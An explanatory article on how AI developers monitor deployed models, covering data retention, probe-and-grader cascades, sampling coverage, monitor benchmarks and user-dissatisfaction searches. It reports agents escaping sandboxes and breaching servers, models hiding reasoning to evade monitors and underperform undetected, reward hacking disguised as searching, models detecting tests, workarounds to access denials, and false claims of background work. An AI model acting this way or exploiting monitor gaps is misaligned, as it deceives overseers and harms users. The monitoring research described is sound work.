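# Monitoring AI models in use: detecting unintended behaviour, protecting users' data and acting on what is found

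## What is monitored after a model is released, and why is earlier testing not enough?

Monitoring after release means examining what an AI model does once people are using it. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all run automated systems over their traffic, meaning all the requests that reach a model and the responses it gives. A monitor is any automated system that examines this traffic and flags possible problems. Some monitors check each exchange as it happens. Others search stored records for patterns, so what a company can find depends partly on which records it has kept.

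Much of this effort goes into catching misuse, meaning harm that a user tries to cause with the model's help. In September 2024, for example, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to generate spam aimed at search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the pattern across accounts revealed the network, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), an article about a tool that sorts conversations into topics without staff reading them.

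Unintended behaviour is anything a model does that its developer did not want, whatever the user asked for. GPT-5.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, though no user had asked it to. OpenAI's researchers named this calculator hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues class it as a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in a way the developer did not intend.

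Some cases are both misuse and unintended behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) reports cyberattacks that can include "agents autonomously engaging in destructive behavior". A person started the agent in order to do harm, which is misuse. Insofar as the agent then chose destructive steps by itself, its behaviour was also unintended.

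The distinction affects how a company responds. Closing a spammer's account stops the spammer, but if a behaviour appears in everybody's conversations, the developer has to change the model or the software around it. The evidence needed also differs, since a grader can detect calculator hacking in a single response to any user, whereas Anthropic found the spam network only by comparing accounts.

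The usual unit for counting is the turn, which is one user message and the model's response to it. Agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks, sometimes over hundreds of steps) need a larger unit, the trajectory. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task, including its messages, reasoning and tool use.

Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs, usually given per 100,000 turns. In ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking at 35.2 per 100,000 turns, or about one in 2,800. They got the figure from a grader, a language model instructed to decide whether an output shows a given behaviour, and graders make mistakes.

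Two numbers describe those mistakes. Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. Suppose 100,000 turns contain 35 real cases, and a monitor flags 50 turns, of which 28 are real cases. Its recall is 28 out of 35, or 80%, and its precision is 28 out of 50, or 56%. Counting the flags would give a prevalence of 50 per 100,000 turns, when the true prevalence is 35.

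### What tests before release miss

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are sets of prompts or tasks with a way of scoring the results. Evaluations remain the main way to see how a model handles dangerous or difficult requests. Williams and colleagues give three reasons why good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Earlier testing is not enough partly because someone has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. When GPT-5.1 came out, for example, nobody had listed calculator hacking among the failures to track. More tests help, but they cannot cover everything. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, point out that people can phrase the same task in too many ways to check them all, and that some failures come from interactions nobody considered beforehand.

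Test prompts are also unrepresentative, mostly because testers deliberately pick ones that are likely to make a model fail. This helps them find the model's weaknesses, but the results give little idea of how often it will fail in normal use. OpenAI has a test suite made of real user prompts that had previously led its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether results on this suite could predict if a type of disallowed content, such as sexual content, would become more or less common with a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the suite predicted the direction correctly in 7, which is about as good as chance. However, 13 cases from one company's suite is a small sample.

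A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete trajectories, some from real ChatGPT use and some from tests, and asked it to tell them apart. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the trajectories in each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

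Those percentages show how easily a model can tell a test from real use when asked, but not whether it thinks about this while it works. To check that, the researchers searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, for explicit statements that somebody was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, and in 1.2% of samples from tests for reward hacking. They found none in tests of ordinary ability, such as mathematics and coding. The rate in real traffic was 0.018%. The problem therefore seems to be worst where it does the most damage, in tests meant to reveal whether a model would deceive its developers. A model could also notice a test without writing it down, in which case these figures are too low.

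### The arithmetic of scale

Even a broad, realistic test that the model cannot recognise as a test can be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a model fails in a particular way once in 100,000 turns, and its developer tests it on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the kind of traffic it will receive. Each prompt has a 0.99999 chance of not triggering the failure, so the chance that none of them does is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905. The developer therefore has roughly a 10% chance of seeing the failure at all.

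Now put the model into a service that handles 100 million turns a day. The same failure occurs about 1,000 times a day.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in 100,000 prompts, a developer would need to test about 300,000 representative prompts before release. This assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the number of prompts doubles. Testers can find the failure with fewer prompts by choosing ones that are likely to trigger it, but only if they already have some idea what triggers it.

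Williams and colleagues try to narrow the gap by replaying real past conversations through an unreleased OpenAI model, but this method can also miss rare failures. In their example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million, where the chance of seeing it is again about 10%. They also set in advance the lowest rate at which they would expect to detect a new behaviour, around 3 in 100,000. A behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times a day in the imagined service.

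Earlier testing is still useful, because monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to somebody, and some failures are too serious to allow even once. Williams and colleagues want stress tests to continue for those cases. The evidence about frequent but less serious failures is in real traffic.

### Which traffic a provider can examine

A provider can look at only some of its traffic, and what it may keep depends on how the customer accesses the model.

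Consumer apps keep long records because users want to return to their old chats. Deleting a chat does not always erase it. OpenAI can keep deleted chats that it has already de-identified (stripped of names, account links and similar identifiers) or that it must keep for security or legal reasons, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. In OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*, for example, a court ordered the company to keep deleted chats. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to 2 years and the classification scores for up to 7, according to its *How long do you store my data?* If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

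Businesses and programmers mostly use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends requests to the model. AI companies keep records of this use chiefly to catch abuse. OpenAI can extend its normal retention period where the law requires it or where it needs the data to prevent harm. Google's logging differs between its two services. On the developer API, it stores everything for a fixed time, as set out in its *Abuse monitoring*. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, it logs only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, and large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

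Anthropic's descriptions of how long it keeps API data do not quite match. In June 2026 the company was deleting API requests and responses within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* By late November it kept no conversation content by default except for its most capable models, according to *API and data retention*, although the settings listed there still label 30-day retention as standard. The table uses the June figure.

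| Provider | Traffic | How long the provider normally keeps content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Claude consumer apps | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Google | Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days |
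| Google | Gemini developer API | 55 days |
| Google | Google Cloud, most Google models | Up to 90 days, flagged prompts only |

A provider may still store a customer's conversations under an enterprise contract. Anthropic's chat products for companies, for example, save them much as its consumer apps do. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store a customer's requests and responses.

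Even these contracts have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw particular models from the arrangement after written notice. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to 2 years. Google clears content and identifiers from its logs, but Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* lists features that the arrangement does not cover. If a request uses Google Search or Google Maps, Google stores the prompt and the output for 30 days, and the customer cannot turn this off.

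OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that automated checks still run on each interaction as it passes through, even under zero retention. But these checks cannot compare one interaction with another. OpenAI says they can therefore miss, for example, attackers who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards from several accounts, or an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

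Anthropic decided that this gap was too large for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026 it required data from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. Customers objected, and in September the company announced a compromise in which the customer holds the data.

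*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz, Bloomberg) reports that prompts and responses must still be kept for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud storage and under the customer's encryption keys. An early version of the option was due in late November. Anthropic's software scans the stored text from time to time. If it finds something, the customer gets the details, while Anthropic gets an alert but cannot see the text. OpenAI is testing a similar system. Both were built mainly to detect misuse, and the signals that Anthropic names (work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, stolen credentials) all point to it. The arrangement looks less useful for studying unintended behaviour, since Anthropic cannot read what its model did unless the customer shares it.

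Opting out of training does not opt users out of monitoring, though they could easily confuse the two. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and its human reviewers may still look at them to protect users and the public. However, opting out does remove people from research. Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, employee accounts, enterprise and API customers, users of the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The rates they report may therefore not apply to a company whose agents work on its own files through the API.

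When a model runs on other people's machines, its developer may see even less. On Amazon Bedrock and parts of Google Cloud, the cloud company handles the data under its own rules. Anthropic says the records retained for its strongest models stay in the cloud provider's environment, while Google tells customers that they must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, and the developer receives no traffic from those copies.

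A company can best see how its own employees use its models. Employees often use them as agents with access to internal code, and Williams and colleagues count internal use as deployment. They consider it essential to assess risks before an internal release, especially the risk of misaligned behaviour. For one experiment, they drew roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, limited to cases where they had the complete state of the code the agent was working on.

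## How are millions of model outputs screened for bad behaviour?

No company employs enough people to read millions of conversations, and having a strong language model read them all would take a great deal of computing power. Companies therefore screen in stages. They run an automated check that needs little computing power on every conversation, run a more demanding check on those the first one flags, and have people review the few that remain. This is usually called a cascade.

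### How a cascade narrows the search

Suppose a service handles 10 million turns, and 1,000 of them contain real misbehaviour. The low-compute check has a recall of 95%, so it flags 950 of the real cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless turns, which adds 99,990 false alarms. Its precision is therefore about 0.94%, and a person reviewing all 100,940 flagged turns by hand would find about one real case in every 106.

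A language model then checks the 100,940 flagged turns. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless turns. It passes on 855 of the 950 real cases and about 1,000 of the 99,990 false alarms, so people receive about 1,855 cases, of which 46% are real.

The cascade has missed 145 real cases, 50 at the first check and 95 at the language model. A case has to get through every stage to reach a person, so each extra stage can only increase the number missed. It therefore makes sense to set the first check to flag generously, because the language model can discard a false alarm later but can't recover a case that was never passed to it.

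In return, the company saves a lot of computing. If the language model uses 100 times as much computing per turn as the first check, the cascade uses about a fiftieth of what the language model would use to read everything.

These figures assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently. This assumption hardly affects the real cases, because with these recall rates both checks flag between 850 and 900 of them however much the mistakes overlap. It matters far more for false alarms, because both checks may wrongly flag the same harmless turns, such as conversations in which a security engineer is testing their own company's network. If the language model wrongly flags 10% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, people receive about 10,850 cases, and only 8% of them are real.

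### OpenAI's October 2026 system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a cascade of four automated layers followed by human review. The system mainly covers OpenAI's own activity (training, testing and employees' work), and a modified version covers some customers.

The cheapest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes thousands of numbers called activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

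score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. The probe flags an output when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

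OpenAI runs its probes on every token, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). NDTV Profit (2026), an Indian business news outlet, reported that OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts extra false alarms as a result.

Anything the probes flag goes to a reviewer, a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted, according to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site. The reviewer needs the run of steps because each step may look harmless by itself. After meeting this problem with an earlier agent, OpenAI paused that agent's deployment and built monitoring that judges a whole sequence of actions, according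 to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*.

Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer: employees' use of the coding agent Codex, and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) on the most capable models. For both, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would help when a single turn lasts a long time.

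If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It can also look up what an evaluation was for, which matters because an agent that attacks a server may be following the test's instructions.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need someone to step in, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox (the closed environment it is meant to work in). The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

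For sensitive work (internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning), a further automated stage compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, other system records and information about past incidents. A transcript contains what the agent wrote and which tools it called, while a network log can show which machines it contacted, so the comparison can reveal something the agent's own account leaves out. For less sensitive work, the security investigator can alert people directly.

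High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones automatically pause the work in question. Because of false alarms, the company still can't page people at all hours about everything. According to Diario TI, only alerts about the training of frontier models (the most capable ones) can wake someone at night. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

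How much OpenAI monitors depends on how capable the model is. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model can run tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most of the work done by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varied a lot between types of work.

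Customers get a reduced version of the monitoring, which does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company added misalignment monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, though the October description leaves out some API requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if the monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues, and in the API the task stops. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

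OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. The system also complies with zero data retention, which can leave the monitor with less context.

### Why OpenAI also checks a random 5%

A probe learns from examples, so it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data. OpenAI is still studying how well its probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. In the meantime, it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag.

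In the invented example, sampling 5% of the unflagged turns looks very inefficient. The first check leaves 9,899,060 turns unflagged, so the sample adds about 495,000 and gives the language model nearly six times as much to read. The unflagged turns contain only 50 real cases, so the sample includes two or three of them on average.

| What the language model reads | Turns | Real cases it flags | False alarms it raises |
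|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged turns only | 100,940 | 855 | about 1,000 |
| Flagged turns and a random 5% of the rest | about 595,900 | about 857 | about 5,950 |

The sample is much more useful if the initial check misses a new kind of misbehaviour entirely. Suppose this misbehaviour also occurs 1,000 times in the 10 million turns, and the initial check flags none of it. The sample would still send about 50 cases to the language model, which would otherwise receive none. If its recall is still 90%, the language model would flag about 45 of them, which is plenty for someone to notice a pattern and train a new probe.

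The sample also lets the company estimate how many cases its cheap check misses. Each real case found in a 5% sample represents about 20 among the unflagged turns. One batch of 10 million turns is too small for a reliable estimate, because there is about a 10% chance that the language model would find no missed cases. Over 30 batches it would find about 68, enough to estimate the total missed at around 1,500, give or take a few hundred. However, someone would first have to separate those 68 from about 150,000 false alarms, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of the later stages of the cascade.

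The estimate could also be wrong if the language model misses the same cases as the low-compute check. If it misses all of them, the low-compute check will appear perfect. Using different kinds of evidence at different stages should reduce this risk. OpenAI's probes use activations and its reviewer uses text, so one may catch a case that the other misses.

### Other monitors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

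The monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 was simpler. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time, reviewed employees' sessions with coding agents within 30 minutes after they ended. It had access to the full conversation, including the chain of thought and the results of every tool call. It gave suspicious cases a category and severity level and sent them to people, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

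Over five months, this monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, or at most one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts. Many of those came from staff deliberately trying to provoke the agents.

Some findings led to changes. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the workarounds, so it rewrote the instructions. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

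The October system keeps the central idea of the March monitor, which is that a language model reads all of employees' coding work. The main changes are that checks now also happen during a session, automated investigators sift the flags before people see them, and the system extends to training and evaluations. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

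A model that monitors copies of itself may share their blind spots or even conceal their bad behaviour. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this risk in March and said they ran several monitors over each trajectory, including some that used older models.

Anthropic has published less about how its stages fit together. In an April 2026 risk document, it discusses asynchronous monitoring, which examines activity without delaying it, separately from blocking interventions, which can stop an action before it takes effect. A blocking check has to be fast and its false alarms interrupt people's work, while an asynchronous check can take longer but may detect a problem only after the damage is done. OpenAI's system combines the two approaches. Most of it runs asynchronously, but certain alerts pause the work.

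Anthropic has since extended its asynchronous monitoring to most other ways its employees use frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to run inside them. Most of that training has resumed, but some environments remain paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

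In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described a cascade that starts with activation probes and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's cascade examines both the prompt and the response, and looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's examines only the prompt, and looks for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's researchers found that some existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) still worked more than 1% of the time against every method they tried.

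Both systems target misuse. They show that probes are accurate enough and use little enough compute for real products, but they provide little evidence about detecting unintended behaviour. A request for help with a weapon is usually visible in the conversation, whereas an agent may exceed its authority while working on an ordinary request.

### What thin coverage misses

A monitor's recall applies only to the traffic it examines. If the cascade in the invented example covered 90% of the traffic, it would catch about 77% of all real cases instead of 85.5%, assuming the uncovered traffic is no worse than the rest. It may be worse, because gaps in coverage tend to be in unusual setups.

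Coverage can be much lower than 90%. Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of one part of its traffic, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the cybersecurity content of the company's August 2026 risk report. The blog adds that all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in that part of the traffic. The rating rose from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the report for the evaluation group METR, but they worked only from the report's internal version and did not test the monitoring.

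At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the sample has a 99.8% chance of missing any given occurrence of a behaviour. The chance of missing all n occurrences is 0.998ⁿ, so a behaviour has to occur about 347 times before the company is more likely than not to have sampled at least one case.

| Share of traffic sampled | Chance of sampling a single event | Occurrences for a 50% chance of sampling one | Occurrences for a 95% chance |
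|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 500 | 347 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 14 | 59 |

The table assumes the monitor recognises every case in its sample. If it recognises only 90% of them, the 347 occurrences become 385. The table also assumes the occurrences are spread out. If the company samples whole sessions and one agent misbehaves 347 times in a single session, the chance of catching it is still 1 in 500.

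Sparse sampling works better for common behaviours. Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking in about one turn in 2,800. At that rate, a 0.2% sample of 10 million turns would contain about seven cases, enough to show that the problem exists and roughly how common it is. But an agent that breaks into another company's systems may do it only once, and a 0.2% sample would almost certainly miss it.

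Random samples also make it easier to compare one model with the next. The number of outputs a monitor flags depends partly on where the developer sets its threshold, and a random sample judged the same way each time avoids much of that problem. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training and deployment among the company's ways of measuring alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

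Besides sampling, gaps in coverage can arise when a classifier doesn't run on part of a company's traffic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. These classifiers target misuse, but monitors for unintended behaviour can just as easily have the same gap.

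A company may also overestimate its coverage. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside its monitoring. According to Diario TI, outside reviewers later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

### How well do the monitors work?

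OpenAI tested its October system by running recorded behaviour from a real failure through its current monitors. In July 2026, some of the company's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

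The result is encouraging, but a replay is an easy test in some ways. OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after the incident, so it already knew what they needed to catch. A replay also ensures that the monitor receives the record, whereas in July OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations. Based on its own tests, the company believes the safeguards it already had on customers' traffic would have prevented the incident. So the failure in July seems to have been mainly a lack of coverage, which a replay cannot test. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

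A live case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation. The case shows that the whole process, from flag to human response, can work under real conditions, but not how often the monitors miss something.

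A monitor's misses in real traffic are hard to measure, because that requires knowing about the cases it did not find. In March, OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every incident that employees had separately reported. That test is fairly easy to pass, since employees report what they happen to notice, and subtle misbehaviour is harder for both people and monitors to spot. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

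OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors that used GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those that used GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The October description gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot replace the numbers in the invented example with real ones.

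Public benchmarks do provide numbers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half of the samples contain misbehaviour, and each has a harmless counterpart for the same task. They fall into three groups:

- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code (1,172 samples)
- sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt pulls the model away from an answer it would otherwise get right (962)
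- specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in the task (876)

For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that a response was a real case before it went into the benchmark. The researchers report two error rates:

miss rate = missed cases ÷ all real cases

false alarm rate = harmless samples flagged ÷ all harmless samples

The miss rate is 100% minus recall. The false alarm rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be very different. The cheap check in the invented example has a false alarm rate of 1%, yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong. On a benchmark where half of the samples are real cases, its precision would be about 99%. Benchmark scores can therefore make a monitor look far more precise than it would be in traffic where real cases are rare.

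Yang and colleagues found large differences between models. Those that missed less misbehaviour generally had a higher false alarm rate, and open-source models missed more than proprietary ones. The researchers then trained a small open model on 153,581 further samples to see if it would become a better monitor. It improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples and did not reliably recognise new kinds. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep sampling traffic that its probes do not flag.

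Probes have done better on unfamiliar cases in at least one study. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* broke misalignment down into 18 smaller signs and trained linear probes to detect each one, rather than training a single probe for misalignment in general. On test cases unlike the training data, covering five kinds of misaligned behaviour, the probes scored an AUROC of 0.935, about as good as a strong language model acting as grader. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

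A probe with an AUROC of 0.935 is good, but it may not be enough for screening by itself. If the scores of bad and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the probe would catch only about 43% of bad cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. To catch 95%, it would have to flag about 31% of harmless cases too. Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the researchers found few false alarms on ordinary conversations. Still, the calculation suggests why a company would use a language model as a second check after its probes, even if the two have similar AUROC scores.

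The newest models also reveal less in their chain of thought, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect for reviewers that rely on it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes succeeded at certain sabotage tasks. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next Astra model is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

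This makes it harder to interpret a fall in the number of flags. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The most likely explanation is that Astra behaves better, since it also did better in tests that scored its actions. For example, in a simulated hacking test without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But a model whose reasoning reveals less would also receive fewer flags, even if its behaviour had not changed.

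## How do providers find failures they did not anticipate?

A grader can miss a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions do not describe, even when the misbehaviour is plainly visible, just as a probe can miss kinds that were not in its training examples.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents fix known bugs in real software. Some agents ran git log, a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official fix from it. The researchers showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked if anything looked suspicious. It called the command "a routine investigation step". After the researchers described the trick, it flagged the same command at once. This is only one case, but it shows that a capable model can miss a problem simply because nobody has told it what to look for.

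Classifiers can fail in a similar way. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a safety classifier on data in which every tool call succeeded and counted as safe. They then tested it on conversations in which the assistant used a tool that didn't exist, or told the user that a failed call had worked. The classifier had apparently learned that tool calls are safe, and it caught only 0.6% of these conversations, compared with 90.8% of unsafe conversations that resembled its training data.

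OpenAI's random 5% sample only partly solves this problem, because the language model that reads the sample may also miss the behaviour. Researchers have therefore tried searching for signs that often accompany failures of any kind: a user who becomes unhappy, an agent that acts differently from other agents, or a conversation unlike those the monitor has processed before.

### Users who become unhappy

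When a model lets its users down, they often react, even if they don't know exactly what went wrong. At OpenAI, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used these reactions to search past ChatGPT conversations, all from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. The search has three steps:

1. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
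2. It considers whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, then explains the problem and quotes the evidence.
3. Language models group similar diagnoses and summarise each group, much as Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by topic.

In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. A grader reading only the request and the code would have had trouble spotting the mistake, because the user's intention became clear only afterwards.

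In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background. The user waited for hours, increasingly frustrated, before ChatGPT admitted this. The grader identified the false promises by comparing ChatGPT's statements at different times.

When a user's mood got worse during a conversation, the model was roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but not a very strong one. Sheahan does not say how common the mood changes or the violations were, so suppose that mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching only the conversations where mood worsens would then cover 200 violations and miss 900. It would also cover 9,800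 conversations with no violation, so picking out the violations depends mostly on the grader's diagnosis.

Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as graders on a mix of real conversations and conversations in which human testers had tried to provoke bad behaviour. Each grader rated the severity of the problems it found from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to those of human experts, followed by o3's and then o1's. The models ranked in the same order on F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Letting a grader think for longer also made its severity ratings more accurate, but using a more capable model improved them more.

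O1 was only about a year old at the time, so this kind of search may have become practical recently. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, which may do better. However, problems were more common in the test than they are in real traffic, so the graders would probably be less precise in actual use.

As a further check, Sheahan used the method to compare three models behind ChatGPT. The graders found more problems with tone in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, which matched complaints that GPT-5 seemed less warm. They also found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These results suggest that the groups reflect real differences between models. But people already knew about those differences, and Sheahan does not say how many of the failures were new to OpenAI.

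Academic research also suggests that users' reactions can help reveal failures. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from ChatGPT users' follow-up messages and checked the results against the users' own reports. This worked to some extent, and a change in how the user was writing was a helpful sign. *TRACE* (2026) applies a similar method to agents. It checks for failed tool calls and abandoned sessions as well as complaints and repeated requests, then passes suspicious cases to a second model that looks for the cause.

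Users can also point out errors that a grader would overlook. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and had models revise the answers that users had criticised. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed it in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without.

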